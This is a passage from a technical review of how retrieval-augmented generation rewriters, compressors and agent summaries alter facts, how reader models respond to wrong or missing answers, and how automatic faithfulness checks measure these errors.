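The same conflict between a text and prior knowledge also arises when a model answers questions from retrieved text. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) split 4,500 questions into about 35,000 facets, which are sub-questions that each need one fact or reasoning step. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) answered each facet from the retrieved text only, from the text together with prior knowledge, and without any text.

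They classed a facet as "evidence overridden" when the search had found relevant text and the model failed with that text alone but succeeded in at least one of the other modes. This applied to 28.4% of the facets from medical questions and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA. The search found nothing relevant for only 7.0% and 5.8%, respectively. On the medical questions, the rate of overridden evidence was 12.5% for Gemini and 38.2% for Llama.

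Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models often ignore good evidence, but their definition can also include cases where the evidence was on topic and didn't contain the answer. In their worked example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The model gave no answer from the text alone, but correctly named Billy Vessels when it could use prior knowledge. Both facets of this question count as overridden, although the paper attributes one of them to insufficient retrieved evidence.

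In a case like that, the model uses prior knowledge to fill a gap, not to replace anything in the source. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often models reject a fact that the source states. The study also tested only readers, in a pipeline without a rewriter, though a rewriter built on the same models could well behave similarly.

### A question that presupposes its answer

A rewriter reads the question as well as the passage, so it can take facts from either. In the hypothetical case of Elsa Marr's film, the word "drama" came from the question. Real rewriters plausibly do the same, because their task is to produce text that helps answer the question, and reusing the question's wording is a simple way to do that.

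*Familiarity-Aware Evidence Compression for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jung, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains an example that may illustrate this. The paper presents FaviComp, the compressor that credited Kylie Minogue with writing "Can't Get You Out of My Head". One test question asks for a film of an Offenbach opera "written by a Hungarian British screenwriter". The retrieved passage names *The Tales of Hoffmann* (1951) and credits Michael Powell and Emeric Pressburger jointly with writing, producing and directing it. In FaviComp's version, Pressburger, "a Hungarian-British screenwriter", wrote the film, and the two men directed it.

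The rewriter removed Powell's writing credit, which made the text fit the question better than the source does. The reader then gave the expected answer, the film's title. Given an ordinary summary that kept the joint credit, it had answered "Emeric Pressburger".

The question may not have caused the change in this example, because FaviComp also adds prior knowledge by design. An experimenter could test the question's effect by giving a rewriter the same passage with either a neutral question or one containing a false assumption, then counting how often the assumption appears in the rewrite. Using invented people and films would prevent prior knowledge from affecting the results. Training may strengthen the question's effect, through rewards based on answer accuracy or through examples that a model wrote from the target question, which the QREAM paper tests.

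### Pressure to be short

A short rewrite has to leave things out, and a rewriter that compresses several statements into one sentence may join them wrongly. The 27 set-ups in *When Less is More* allow a fairly clean test of compression, because they include the same model at three rates. Qwen 4B's accuracy barely changed between 4-fold and 16-fold compression but fell sharply at 64-fold. At these three rates, it scored 0.84, 0.83 and 0.62 on the overwriting test, and 0.83, 0.83 and 0.44 on the drift test.

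At 64-fold compression, four memory tokens stand for 256 tokens of text, and the BLEU score for Qwen 4B falls to 0.27. This makes it harder to tell what kind of error occurred. A wrong answer may mean that the fact was lost and the decoder guessed, rather than that the decoder replaced a fact that was still there.

The paper also gives an argument from information theory for why details suffer. Let X be the source, Z its compressed version and S the gist of the source. Then

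I(X; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z | S)

The left side is the total information that Z carries about the source. The first term on the right is the part about the gist, and the second is the part about details that the gist does not determine, such as which of two people made the call. If a length limit caps this total, a compressor that preserves more of the gist can preserve less of the detail.

This applies to both written summaries and memory tokens. But it doesn't predict the length at which errors begin, or whether a rewriter will drop a detail, which is often harmless, or get it wrong.

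Results from text rewriters suggest that length alone is a poor guide to accuracy. In its comparison, BIDER had the best answers with only 77 tokens. FaviComp writes less than the same compressor does with a plain summary prompt (it shortens HotpotQA documents about 23-fold, against 19-fold), yet it adds facts that the documents don't contain. To measure the effect of length, researchers would need to change the word limit, keep everything else fixed and check individual facts.

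### Text in the middle of a long input

Models tend to miss text in the middle of a long input, which could affect rewriters as well as readers. *Unsupervised Information Refinement Training of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the accuracy of Llama 2 depended on the position of the useful passages among the search results. The largest relative drop in accuracy ranged from 6% to 16% across four datasets. The proportion of useful passages mattered much more, with drops of 47% to 59%.

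Llama 2 was answering questions in this test, not rewriting, and the figures don't show a problem specific to the middle of the input. They do make it likely that a rewriter would also overlook some passages because of their position. That would directly cause an omission. A wrong fact would appear only if the rewriter then filled the gap from prior knowledge or from another passage about a similar person or work, and it is a guess that rewriters do this. CompAct may avoid some of the problem because it reads only five documents at a time.

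### Systems that add prior knowledge on purpose

Several systems deliberately mix the model's knowledge with the retrieved text, because that text often lacks the answer and is sometimes wrong. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, ran Google searches for about 1,000 benchmark questions and found that roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not directly contain the answer. They then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without the search results. In 19.2% of cases, the two answers conflicted and one of them was right. The model's own knowledge was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the search results in the other 52.6%, so a perfectly faithful rewriter would pass on the wrong answer in almost half of them.

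FaviComp does the mixing while it writes. At each step, two models propose the next token. The compressor sees the question and the documents, and the reader sees only the question, so its proposals come from prior knowledge. FaviComp picks the token cᵢ with the highest value of

α log P_reader(cᵢ | q, c₍<i₎) + (1 − α) log P_compressor(cᵢ | q, d, c₍<i₎)

Here q is the question, d the documents and c₍<i₎ the text so far. The weight α is 0.5 by default, so the two models count equally.

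FaviComp can replace a correct fact from the documents with a wrong one if the reader model has learned the wrong fact and gives it a high probability. In an invented example, the documents correctly describe a film as a comedy. The compressor gives "comedy" a probability of 0.6 and "drama" 0.3, while the reader gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With equal weights, FaviComp picks the token with the larger product of the two probabilities. The product is 0.06 for "comedy" (0.6 × 0.1) and 0.21 for "drama" (0.3 × 0.7), so FaviComp writes "drama".

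The mixture often improves the answers. With a 3-billion-parameter compressor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reader, Jung and colleagues got 33.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 30.1% when the same compressor wrote a plain summary. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy was 29.6% with the mixture and 25.7% with the plain summary. On the multi-hop benchmarks, FaviComp beat the other compressors when the documents lacked the answer and did about as well as the others when the documents contained it.

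One question is whether *The Chronicle of Philanthropy* or *Skeptic* appeared first. The documents don't mention *Skeptic*, but FaviComp added that the magazine's first issue came out in 1992, and the reader answered correctly.

Astute RAG keeps the model's memory separate from the search results for longer. The model first writes a passage about the question from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. A label on each passage shows whether it came from memory or from the search. The model then groups the passages that agree, proposes an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised overall accuracy from 55.5% for plain RAG to 61.7%. The model chose the right answer about 80% of the time when its memory conflicted with the search results.

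The third approach trains the model to have this habit. Xu and colleagues, who ran the position test on Llama 2, developed a training method called INFO-RAG. The model completes a sentence from Wikipedia, using the surrounding sentences as its "retrieved" text. In 40% of the training batches, a program first hides or replaces some of the most informative words, and the model must restore them from its own knowledge. In another 40%, the retrieved text doesn't contain the sentence. In the remaining 20%, the model only has to find the sentence and copy it.

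To test the training, researchers replaced the right answers in retrieved passages with other phrases and counted how often the model still answered correctly. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 did so 30.7% of the time before the training and 33.9% after it. When the passages were intact, its score rose from 69.4% to 73.7%.

A model passes this test by answering from its own knowledge when the passage is wrong, which *When Less is More* counts as an error. If a passage says Einstein was born in France, a model that answers "Germany" passes this test and fails the one in *When Less is More*. Both tests are valid because they suit different situations. Prior knowledge helps when the search is poor and the model knows the subject.

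Wang and colleagues found that plain RAG lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on TriviaQA from 82.0% without search to 76.7%. On PopQA, where the model scored only 29.8% without search, plain RAG raised accuracy to 36.0%. A model's prior knowledge is also unreliable for questions about a company's internal manuals or a regulation that changed last month.

Mixing also makes errors harder to trace. FaviComp outputs a single fluent text that doesn't show which facts came from the documents. Comparing it with the documents would flag the 1992 date as unsupported, just as it would flag a wrong date, so an operator who wants such additions can't treat every unsupported fact as an error. Some words may not even come clearly from one model, because a token can have the highest combined score when neither model ranked it first. Jung and colleagues colour the tokens in their examples to show which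 model preferred each one, so a system could record this for later inspection. INFO-RAG uses a single trained model, so there are no separate proposals to record.

Astute RAG makes it easier to trace where a claim came from. When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model wrote a passage of its own that wrongly named Zachary Levi. The intermediate output shows that this name came partly from the model's memory, while four retrieved documents supported Jason Lee, the answer the model chose. Removing the source labels lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall accuracy only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%, so they may be more useful for investigating wrong answers. The labels can be wrong, because the model itself decides which passages belong to each group.

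## How a changed passage becomes a wrong answer

An error in a rewrite does the most damage when it affects the fact that answers the question. The usual check for this is whether the reference answer appears in the text before and after rewriting. This counts the answers that rewriting loses, but further experiments are needed to learn how readers respond to a missing or wrong answer.

### Four possible transitions

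A 1 means that the reference answer appears in a text as a string of characters, and a 0 means that it doesn't. Each question falls into one of four groups. The last column gives invented counts for a test of 100 questions.

| Transition | Source passages | Rewrite | Possible explanation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | No answer | No answer | The search missed the answer. | 10 |
| 0 → 1 | No answer | Answer | The rewriter inferred or remembered it. | 15 |
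| 1 → 1 | Answer | Answer | The rewriter kept it. | 60 |
| 1 → 0 | Answer | No answer | The rewriter dropped, replaced or reworded it. | 15 |

The share of questions with an available answer is P(1 → 1) + P(1 → 0) before rewriting and P(1 → 1) + P(0 → 1) afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the net change:

P(0 → 1) − P(1 → 0)

In this example, the answer is available for 75 questions before rewriting and 75 after, so the net change is zero. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that rewriting had no effect, although 15 questions lost their answer and 15 others gained one. Zhao and colleagues measured the loss rate (1 → 0) only among questions whose passages originally contained the answer. This excludes every question that gained an answer (0 → 1), so the net loss could have been smaller than the rates they measured.

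A 0 → 1 case can be entirely faithful. If a passage names the four members of a band and the question is how many there were, the rewriter can validly infer "four". Or the rewriter may only have reformatted a date to match the reference answer. But it may instead have used an answer memorized in training, which makes the reader's answer correct but unfaithful. All three cases get full marks on a benchmark.

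A rewrite can lead to a wrong answer even when both it and the original passage contain the correct one, because string matching only checks whether the answer appears, not what the sentence says about it. For example, FaviComp's rewrite about "Can't Get You Out of My Head" named Cathy Dennis, but the reader model answered Kylie Minogue.

### Removing the answer from a rewrite

In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues edited rewrites to see how much the reader's score depends on the answer string. They tested four combinations of reader and benchmark with 1,000 questions each, using readers from three families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM) and two benchmarks. They produced rewrites in three ways for each combination, giving twelve runs: with a model from the reader's own family, with DeepSeek-V3, and with the first model followed by DeepSeek-V3, which could revise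 unsupported sentences.

They then gave the reader edited versions of the rewrites:

- Remove: a mask marker (the word "MASK" in square brackets) replaces every occurrence of the reference answer.
- Placebo: the same marker replaces a random stretch of other text with the same number of words.
- Insert: the bare answer goes into a rewrite that lacked it, either in a short note at the start or between two sentences in the middle.

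The placebo controls for the possibility that any gap in a text might confuse a reader. With the Qwen2.5 reader on HotpotQA and a rewriter from the same model family, removing the answer lowered F1 by 40.7 points, and the placebo lowered it by about 12.5. The difference, 28.2 points, is the estimated effect of losing the answer itself. The table gives this difference for all twelve runs, using only 1 → 1 questions.

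| Reader and benchmark | Own-family rewriter | DeepSeek-V3 | Own-family rewriter, then DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 28.2 | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.3 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | 64.1 | 49.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, HotpotQA | 41.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |

Removing the answer lowered scores by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did. This is strong evidence that readers take the answer from the rewrite and seldom recover it by other means, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title that the gains from rewriting come from the answer's presence. The GLM reader's score fell the most when the answer was removed, even though rewriting had not improved it. Its F1 was 73.7 with the original documents and 72.1 with the rewrites. Deleting the answer from the original documents might have lowered scores by a similar amount, but the study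 edited only rewrites.

The insertions had a much smaller effect. Adding the answer in a note at the start raised F1 in 10 of the 12 runs, by 0.7 to 9.7 points, but inserting it in the middle of the text lowered F1 in 9 of the 12. A bare name seems to help a reader little without a sentence that connects it to the question.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rewriter included the reference answer in 79.3% of its HotpotQA rewrites when it was given the question with the documents, but in only 49.8% when it was given the documents alone, even though those rewrites were almost four times as long. The question evidently guides the rewriter towards an answer, and if that answer is wrong, the reader has little other information to use.

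Larger readers gain less from rewriting. With another version of the rewriting prompt, Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 readers of seven sizes on HotpotQA. Rewriting raised F1 by 21.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter reader, 9.3 for the 7-billion one and only 1.0 for the 72-billion one. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, it lowered scores for most of the readers. An operator with a strong reader may therefore risk rewriting errors for a very small improvement in the answers.

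### Why the mask marker can mislead

In an older, simpler test without a placebo, the experimenter masks the answer in the rewrite and compares the reader's score on it with the reader's score on the original documents. If the reader still does better with the masked rewrite, the rewriter must have helped in some way other than supplying the answer, perhaps by organising the evidence.

In this test, F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 17.5 with the original documents to 21.6 with the masked rewrites. Li and colleagues then repeated the test with other replacements for the answer.

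| Replacement for the answer | F1 | Difference from original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Mask marker | 21.6 | +4.1 |
| The word "REMOVED" in square brackets | 13.2 | −4.3 |
| "the answer was removed" | 11.2 | −6.4 |
| "thing" | 9.7 | −7.8 |
| Three hash signs | 14.2 | −3.3 |

The apparent benefit became a loss with all four alternatives to the mask marker. On HotpotQA, the reader performed worse with all five replacements than with the original documents. The mask marker may encourage a model to fill in the blank, but the study doesn't establish why its effect differs. This problem affects the main experiment less because the marker appears in both the remove and placebo versions, so any general effect should cancel out.

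Masking can also miss other forms of the answer, so a rewrite may still contain "Scott" after "Ridley Scott" is removed. A deliberately broad search found possible leftovers like this in 11.6% of the masked 2WikiMultihopQA rewrites, though some were false alarms.

### Replacing the answer with a wrong one

These edits all delete or add the correct answer, whereas the hypothetical rewrite of *The Ferryman's Ledger* inserted a wrong one by replacing Inês Valadar with Edwin Tarrow. A reader given no answer may decline to reply or guess, but one given a wrong name in a well-formed sentence can repeat that name.

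In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) study altered retrieved passages using a method called entity substitution. They choose questions whose answer is a named person, date, number, organisation or place, and replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity.

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) varied the share of a question's passages that they altered. The table shows how often the reader model gave the original or the substituted answer on questions from Natural Questions.

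| Passages altered | Original answer | Substituted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 68.1% |

When a quarter of the passages were altered, the reader usually still gave the original answer, because the other passages supported it. When every passage had the wrong answer, the reader never gave the original one. A rewriter that merges all the passages into one short text creates a situation close to the second, because after a single error, no unaltered passage remains to contradict it.

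Entity substitution is an imperfect stand-in for a rewriter's mistakes. The review *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes that swapping names can break a passage's grammar, which may lower scores by itself. Rewriters usually write grammatical sentences, so their errors could be more likely than swapped names to end up in an answer. The review also describes earlier question-answering systems that relied too much on prior knowledge, and such a system would be more likely to ignore a swapped name.

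Newer models still accept many wrong facts from their input. In *ClashEval* (2024), which put incorrect information into retrieved documents, GPT-4o abandoned its own correct answer more than 60% of the time. Models did this less often when the wrong value was further from the truth, and more often when their confidence in their own answer was low. A model is therefore more likely to accept a date that is off by one year than one that is off by a century, and more likely to accept an error about an obscure novelist than one about Shakespeare.

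A reader model may be even less likely to reject an error that came from the rewriter's prior knowledge. If the two models had similar training, the reader may well have learned the same wrong fact, which would then support the error. None of these studies tests this case directly.

### Readers prefer text that resembles the question

The wording of a passage also affects whether a reader uses it. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave readers two passages for each question, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one that a language model had written from the question alone. Only one of the two led to the correct answer. They kept the passages about the same length and randomized their order.

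When the models were given both a retrieved and a generated passage and only the retrieved one was right, GPT-4 answered 17.7% of the Natural Questions items correctly, and none of the four models exceeded 22.2% on either benchmark. The researchers had selected questions that every model could answer from the retrieved passage alone, so adding a false but well-written passage was enough to make the models answer wrongly most of the time. When only the generated passage was right, GPT-4 scored 91.3%. Cases where only the retrieved passage was right were uncommon, making up about 9% of Natural Questions.

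Tan and colleagues measured the preference with

(G − R) / (G + R)

where G is the share of answers that match the generated passage and R the share that match the retrieved one. The result is 1 if the reader always follows the generated passage and −1 if it always follows the retrieved one.

GPT-3.5 favored generated passages even when they contradicted its own answer from memory, so agreement with prior knowledge cannot be the only reason for the preference. On questions where its remembered answer differed from the answers in both passages, it followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%, which gives a preference of 0.68. It gave its remembered answer less than 1% of the time.

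Similarity to the question seems to matter more. On TriviaQA, the average word overlap with the question was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones, and the preference was generally stronger where this gap was larger. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers couldn't get a model to write passages that answered the question without resembling it.

Tan and colleagues tested completeness by experiment. Retrieval systems often cut articles into fixed-length pieces, which can separate a statement from its context. When the researchers cut longer generated passages the same way, keeping length and similarity to the question about equal, GPT-3.5's preference for the generated passages on Natural Questions fell from 0.75 to 0.48. The result was nearly the same (0.49) when they cut only at the ends of sentences, so the missing context probably mattered more than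 the broken sentences.

Li, Mao and colleagues used the same conflict to test their rewriter, QREAM. Llama 3 answered 19.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly when given a true retrieved passage and a false generated one. Replacing the true passage with QREAM's rewrite of it, while leaving the false passage unchanged, raised accuracy to 77.4%. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 69.4%, and a Mistral reader improved by similar amounts.

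A measure of style in the same paper helps explain the change. It is the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of the question after reading the passage. The scores were −2.53 for retrieved passages, −1.35 for generated ones and −1.45 for QREAM's rewrites, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 8%, 26% and 23% per token. The question is therefore almost as predictable from QREAM's rewrites as from passages that a model wrote for it.

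Li and colleagues present QREAM as a way to make readers use true evidence, and the improvement is large. But it came mainly from changing how the evidence was presented, and a false rewrite can be presented the same way. "Ross Pople worked with Benjamin Britten" matches the wording of its question better than the passage about Michael Tippett does, so a reader given both texts might well use the false one.

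Pairing an accurate original passage with an inaccurate rewrite of it would settle this. The study by Tan and colleagues comes close, but the model that wrote its false passages was not given the source. The preference also matters only when the reader model has more than one text to choose from. If it receives only the rewrite, it has no other passage to compare with a false statement.

### Agents that summarise after every search

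A search agent is a language model that runs a search, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. Such agents can collect a lot of text, so some use a rewriter at every step. Each rewrite can introduce a mistake, and an early mistake can determine what the agent searches for next.

*RECON* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a 3-billion-parameter summariser to an existing agent, Search-R1. After each search, the summariser condenses five passages and the agent sees only the summary. Across seven benchmarks, exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.4% with a 7-billion-parameter agent and from 30.3% to 34.7% with a 3-billion one. These gains can't all be attributed to the summaries, because RECON also retrieved more passages per search and could make up to five searches instead of three, though the larger agent averaged only 1.84 searches per question.

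One of the researchers checked 100 summaries by hand and judged that 14 had lost information needed for the answer. That figure may be too high. In one of the printed examples, the question is what "HP" means in the game *War and Order*, but the documents are about the computer company Hewlett-Packard, and the summary correctly reports that they don't define the term for the game. In another, the question is who was African footballer of the year in 2014. The passage names Yaya Touré among the players who won more than once, but the printed part doesn't give the years. The summary left out his name, which was a useful clue but didn't settle the question.

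Systems that write long research reports pass text through more stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three systems in which some models summarise search results, others write notes from the summaries, and a main model assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where each summary covered several documents, 62.0% of the sampled summary sentences had a fault. In the other two systems, the figures for summaries of single documents were 0.9% and 14.9%. The counts include missing or incomplete citations, and the systems use different models, so merging documents doesn't explain the whole gap.

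In one case, a summariser invented a claim and both later stages repeated it accurately. But Hirsch and colleagues traced only 0.4% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the summaries of search results, and 84.7% to the main model. Their tracing works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so it may miss some earlier errors. The result still suggests that many faulty summaries never affect the report.

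### Rewriting the same text again

RECON summarises each set of search results once. Other agents use compaction, in which a model replaces most of the record of past steps with a summary whenever that record gets too long. Each new summary is based partly on the previous one, so a fact from the first search may be rewritten many times.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-search agent that had to find a publication about sideshow performers, one of whom was 18 inches tall. The agent had identified this performer as Tom Thumb. When the agent's context was compacted, the summary changed the name to Jeffrey Hudson, and the agent then searched for the wrong man and never returned to the original clues. About 90% of the compaction failures in the study were instead omissions, where the summary left out something the agent later needed.

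Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced failed runs to their causes in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do tasks in simulated apps. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary. Nothing in the agent's records supported 22 of those entries, and the records contradicted another 3. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary reduced this to sending the list of films, and the agent sent all of them.

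Only about a fifth of the unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary contained about four, most of them newly written. They were often harmless, since the great majority of the 270 runs succeeded. These rates may not apply to question answering, because the agents were carrying out tasks, and summaries for question answering contain fewer plans.

A simple calculation shows how a small error rate can grow. If every rewrite has a probability p of introducing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n rewrites is

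1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a 5% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error in six rewrites is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With two rewrites, close to RECON's average number of searches, it is about 10%. The 5% is only an illustration, and these figures include errors that don't affect the answer.

Errors from successive rewrites are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has already removed "may" from a sentence can't remove it again. When Belem and colleagues had the small Claude 4.5 model paraphrase medical sentences five times in a row, the share that became more certain rose from 20% after the first paraphrase to 40% after the fifth. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of making a sentence more certain, the share would have reached 67%.

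Repeated rewriting can do more damage than a single pass. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Llama 3.1 translated an English news article into Thai and back several times, introducing further distortions along the way. A second pass meant to correct the first can help or hurt, depending on the model that reads the result. In a test by Li, Hua and colleagues, a second model revised unsupported sentences in the first model's rewrite. On HotpotQA, this lowered F1 from 49.9 to 44.0 with a Qwen2.5 reader but raised it from 48.0 to 57.8 with a Qwen3.5 reader.

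### When a later search can repair the error

Xu and colleagues suggest that RECON's agent can partly make up for lost information by searching again, but they didn't measure how often this happens. It seems most likely when the agent can tell that information is missing. For example, if a summary reads "the documents don't name the award winner," the agent has a reason to try another query, provided it has searches left.

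A wrong name gives the agent no such reason. In the *Ferryman's Ledger* example, an agent that reads "a novel by Edwin Tarrow" already has an answer and will probably stop searching. If the question also asked where the author was born, the agent might discover the mistake, because a search for Tarrow's biography could return a page that describes him as a translator. But the summary of that page would have to keep the word "translator", and the agent would have to notice the conflict.

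A later search can also make the error harder to find. If the agent puts the wrong name into its query, the search returns documents about the wrong person. These documents may be accurate, and the rewriter may summarise them faithfully, but they still lead the agent away from the answer, as happened after Tom Thumb was changed to Jeffrey Hudson.

Searching again may not help, even if it returns the right passage, because the same rewriter processes the passage again. If the first error was random, the second summary may well be correct. But if the error came from the rewriter's prior knowledge or from a false assumption in the question, the rewriter is likely to repeat it, and the agent could take the two matching summaries as confirmation.

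## Automatic faithfulness checks and the error rates they report

An operator can find changed facts by comparing a rewrite with its source passages by hand, but not for thousands of questions a day. Automatic checks use a model to make the comparison. Some test whether the source entails the rewrite, and others split the rewrite into atomic facts and check each one. Researchers also use these checks to measure how often rewriters make errors, so mistakes in the checks can make the published error rates inaccurate.

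### Entailment checks

An entailment check takes the source as its premise and the rewrite as its hypothesis. A model reads both and returns one of three labels:

- Entailed: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true.
- Contradicted: the premise and the hypothesis can't both be true.
- Neutral: the premise leaves the hypothesis open.

The source passage about *The Ferryman's Ledger* entails "The novel first appeared in Lisbon". It contradicts "Edwin Tarrow wrote the novel", assuming the novel has one author. It is neutral on "The novel sold well in Portugal", because it doesn't mention sales.

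If the check covers the whole rewrite at once, one wrong name should be enough for the label "contradicted", but the label doesn't show which name is wrong. Checking one sentence at a time helps locate the error. The premise still has to include all the source passages, because a sentence that combines facts from two documents is entailed by both together but neutral with respect to either alone.

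The operator also has to decide whether to reject neutral rewrites. A system that rejects only contradictions will accept the claim that a theatre closed because its director had resigned, even if the source reports both events and gives no cause. Rejecting neutral rewrites catches that claim but also removes correct additions from the rewriter's prior knowledge.

### Atomic-fact checks

An atomic-fact check first splits the rewrite into short claims, usually with a language model. It then compares each claim with the source and computes the share that the source supports:

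S = supported facts / all facts

The source supports every fact in the *Ferryman's Ledger* rewrite except Tarrow's authorship, so S = 6/7, or about 0.86. An operator who accepts every rewrite scoring at least 0.8 would accept this one, and the reader would name the wrong author.

The table compares that rewrite with some variants of it. The question in each case is who wrote the novel.

| Rewrite | Supported facts | S | Reader's answer |
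|---|---|---|---|
| Names Tarrow as the author | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | Wrong |
| Names Valadar, but has Porto in place of Lisbon | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | Right |
| Names Tarrow and adds 13 accurate facts | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | Wrong |
| Consists only of "Edwin Tarrow wrote the novel *The Ferryman's Ledger*" | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | Wrong |

The score counts every fact equally, even though one fact matters far more than the others for answering the question. Adding accurate but irrelevant facts raises the score without helping the reader. An operator can require S = 1, which in principle is as strict as requiring the source to entail the whole rewrite. The operator can also turn the reader's answer into a claim ("Edwin Tarrow is the author of *The Ferryman's Ledger*") and check that claim separately against the source.

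Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose a rewritten passage says "The theatre closed because its director had resigned", but the source doesn't link the two events. A model splits the sentence into "The theatre closed" and "The director had resigned". The source supports both, so S is 1 and the check misses the invented link. To catch it, the splitter must keep the causal claim as a separate fact.

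S also does not measure omissions. The source passage contains eight facts and the rewrite keeps six, so checking the source's facts against the rewrite gives 6/8 = 0.75. That figure is hard to interpret, because a good short summary may leave out most of its source.

### Three judges and three compressors

Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026), in *EFFCOMP*, used entailment checks to compare RECOMP's abstractive compressor and CompAct with their own system, EffComp, which only copies sentences from the source. They tested all three on the 7,405 questions in the HotpotQA test set. Three inexpensive commercial models judged whether each question's original documents entailed its compressed text.

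In each pair of numbers below, the first is the percentage of neutral verdicts and the second is the percentage of contradictions. The last column gives the sum of the two percentages, averaged over the judges.

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude 3 Haiku | Not entailed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP, abstractive | 35.4 / 18.9 | 0.6 / 55.8 | 21.0 / 28.7 | 53% |
| CompAct | 15.8 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 48.1 | 24.8 / 8.5 | 34% |
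| EffComp | 11.4 / 2.6 | 0.2 / 38.0 | 18.7 / 4.2 | 25% |

All three judges rank the systems in the same order, which is good evidence that RECOMP's text departs from its source more often than CompAct's does. The size of the difference is much less certain. With Gemini as the judge, RECOMP fails almost three times as often as CompAct (54% against 19%), but with GPT-4.1 nano the two rates are close (56% against 49%).

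The compared systems also differ in age, size and how much they compress. In these experiments, RECOMP's small compressor, from 2023, shortened the HotpotQA documents about 132-fold, against 49-fold for CompAct and 40-fold for EffComp. Its 53% failure rate under that much compression can't be used to predict how a large current model would perform.

Xu and colleagues checked 30 HotpotQA summaries by hand and found that 10 were not fully faithful. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The model judges' 53% is just above that range. Human and model judges may apply different standards, and the set-ups also differed, with Xu and colleagues summarising five documents per question and Tungsununtham and colleagues retrieving thirty.

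### Why copied sentences fail the check

EffComp's 25% hallucination rate is puzzling because every sentence it outputs is already in the source. Tungsununtham and colleagues count both neutral and contradicted verdicts as hallucinations. If the 25% measures invented content, it contradicts their claim that copying prevents hallucinations.

Some of it probably comes from lost context. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is Charles Russell, who directed *The Mask* (1994). The actor Ben Stein, who had a role in the film, links the documents. EffComp kept a sentence that begins "He is most well-known on screen as the economics teacher", but dropped the text that identified "he" as Stein. The sentence then breaks off in the middle of a film title and runs into the next document. A strict judge could fairly call this neutral, since the compressed text no longer shows who "he" is,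 but the reader still answered correctly.

The other two systems failed on this question in different ways. RECOMP put Stein in *The Shadow*, another superhero film from 1994, and the reader named that film's director, Russell Mulcahy. CompAct described *The Shadow* without mentioning Stein, and the reader gave the same wrong answer. CompAct's description seems accurate, so an entailment check would probably pass it even though it describes the wrong film. Faithfulness checks aren't designed to detect irrelevance.

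Xu and colleagues assumed that their extractive compressor was mostly faithful. They did cite earlier research, which found that sentences selected from a document sometimes misrepresent it, but much less often than newly written ones.

Most of the failures that Gemini and Claude found in EffComp's text were neutral verdicts. A neutral verdict could result from lost context or from the judge overlooking the copied sentence. The thirty documents in the *Mask* example total about 3,800 tokens, and small models can easily miss a sentence in a text that long.

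The contradictions look more like judge error. A copied sentence can contradict its source if the documents disagree with each other, or if a missing neighbour changes what the sentence means. GPT-4.1 nano found contradictions in 38% of cases, while the other judges found them in 2.6% and 4.2%. Neither cause seems likely to occur in 38% of cases. GPT-4.1 nano also hardly ever used the neutral label for any system, so it may have labelled a text contradicted whenever it couldn't confirm it.

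Without GPT-4.1 nano as a judge, the averages are 52% for RECOMP, 26% for CompAct and 18% for EffComp. The order stays the same, but CompAct's rate falls by almost a quarter. Such rates are more useful for ranking systems than for estimating how many rewrites in a working system are wrong.

### Checkers trained for the task

Some researchers train a smaller model to check claims against documents. MiniCheck, from 2024, was trained on pairs of documents and claims that larger language models generated. It labels each claim as supported or unsupported.

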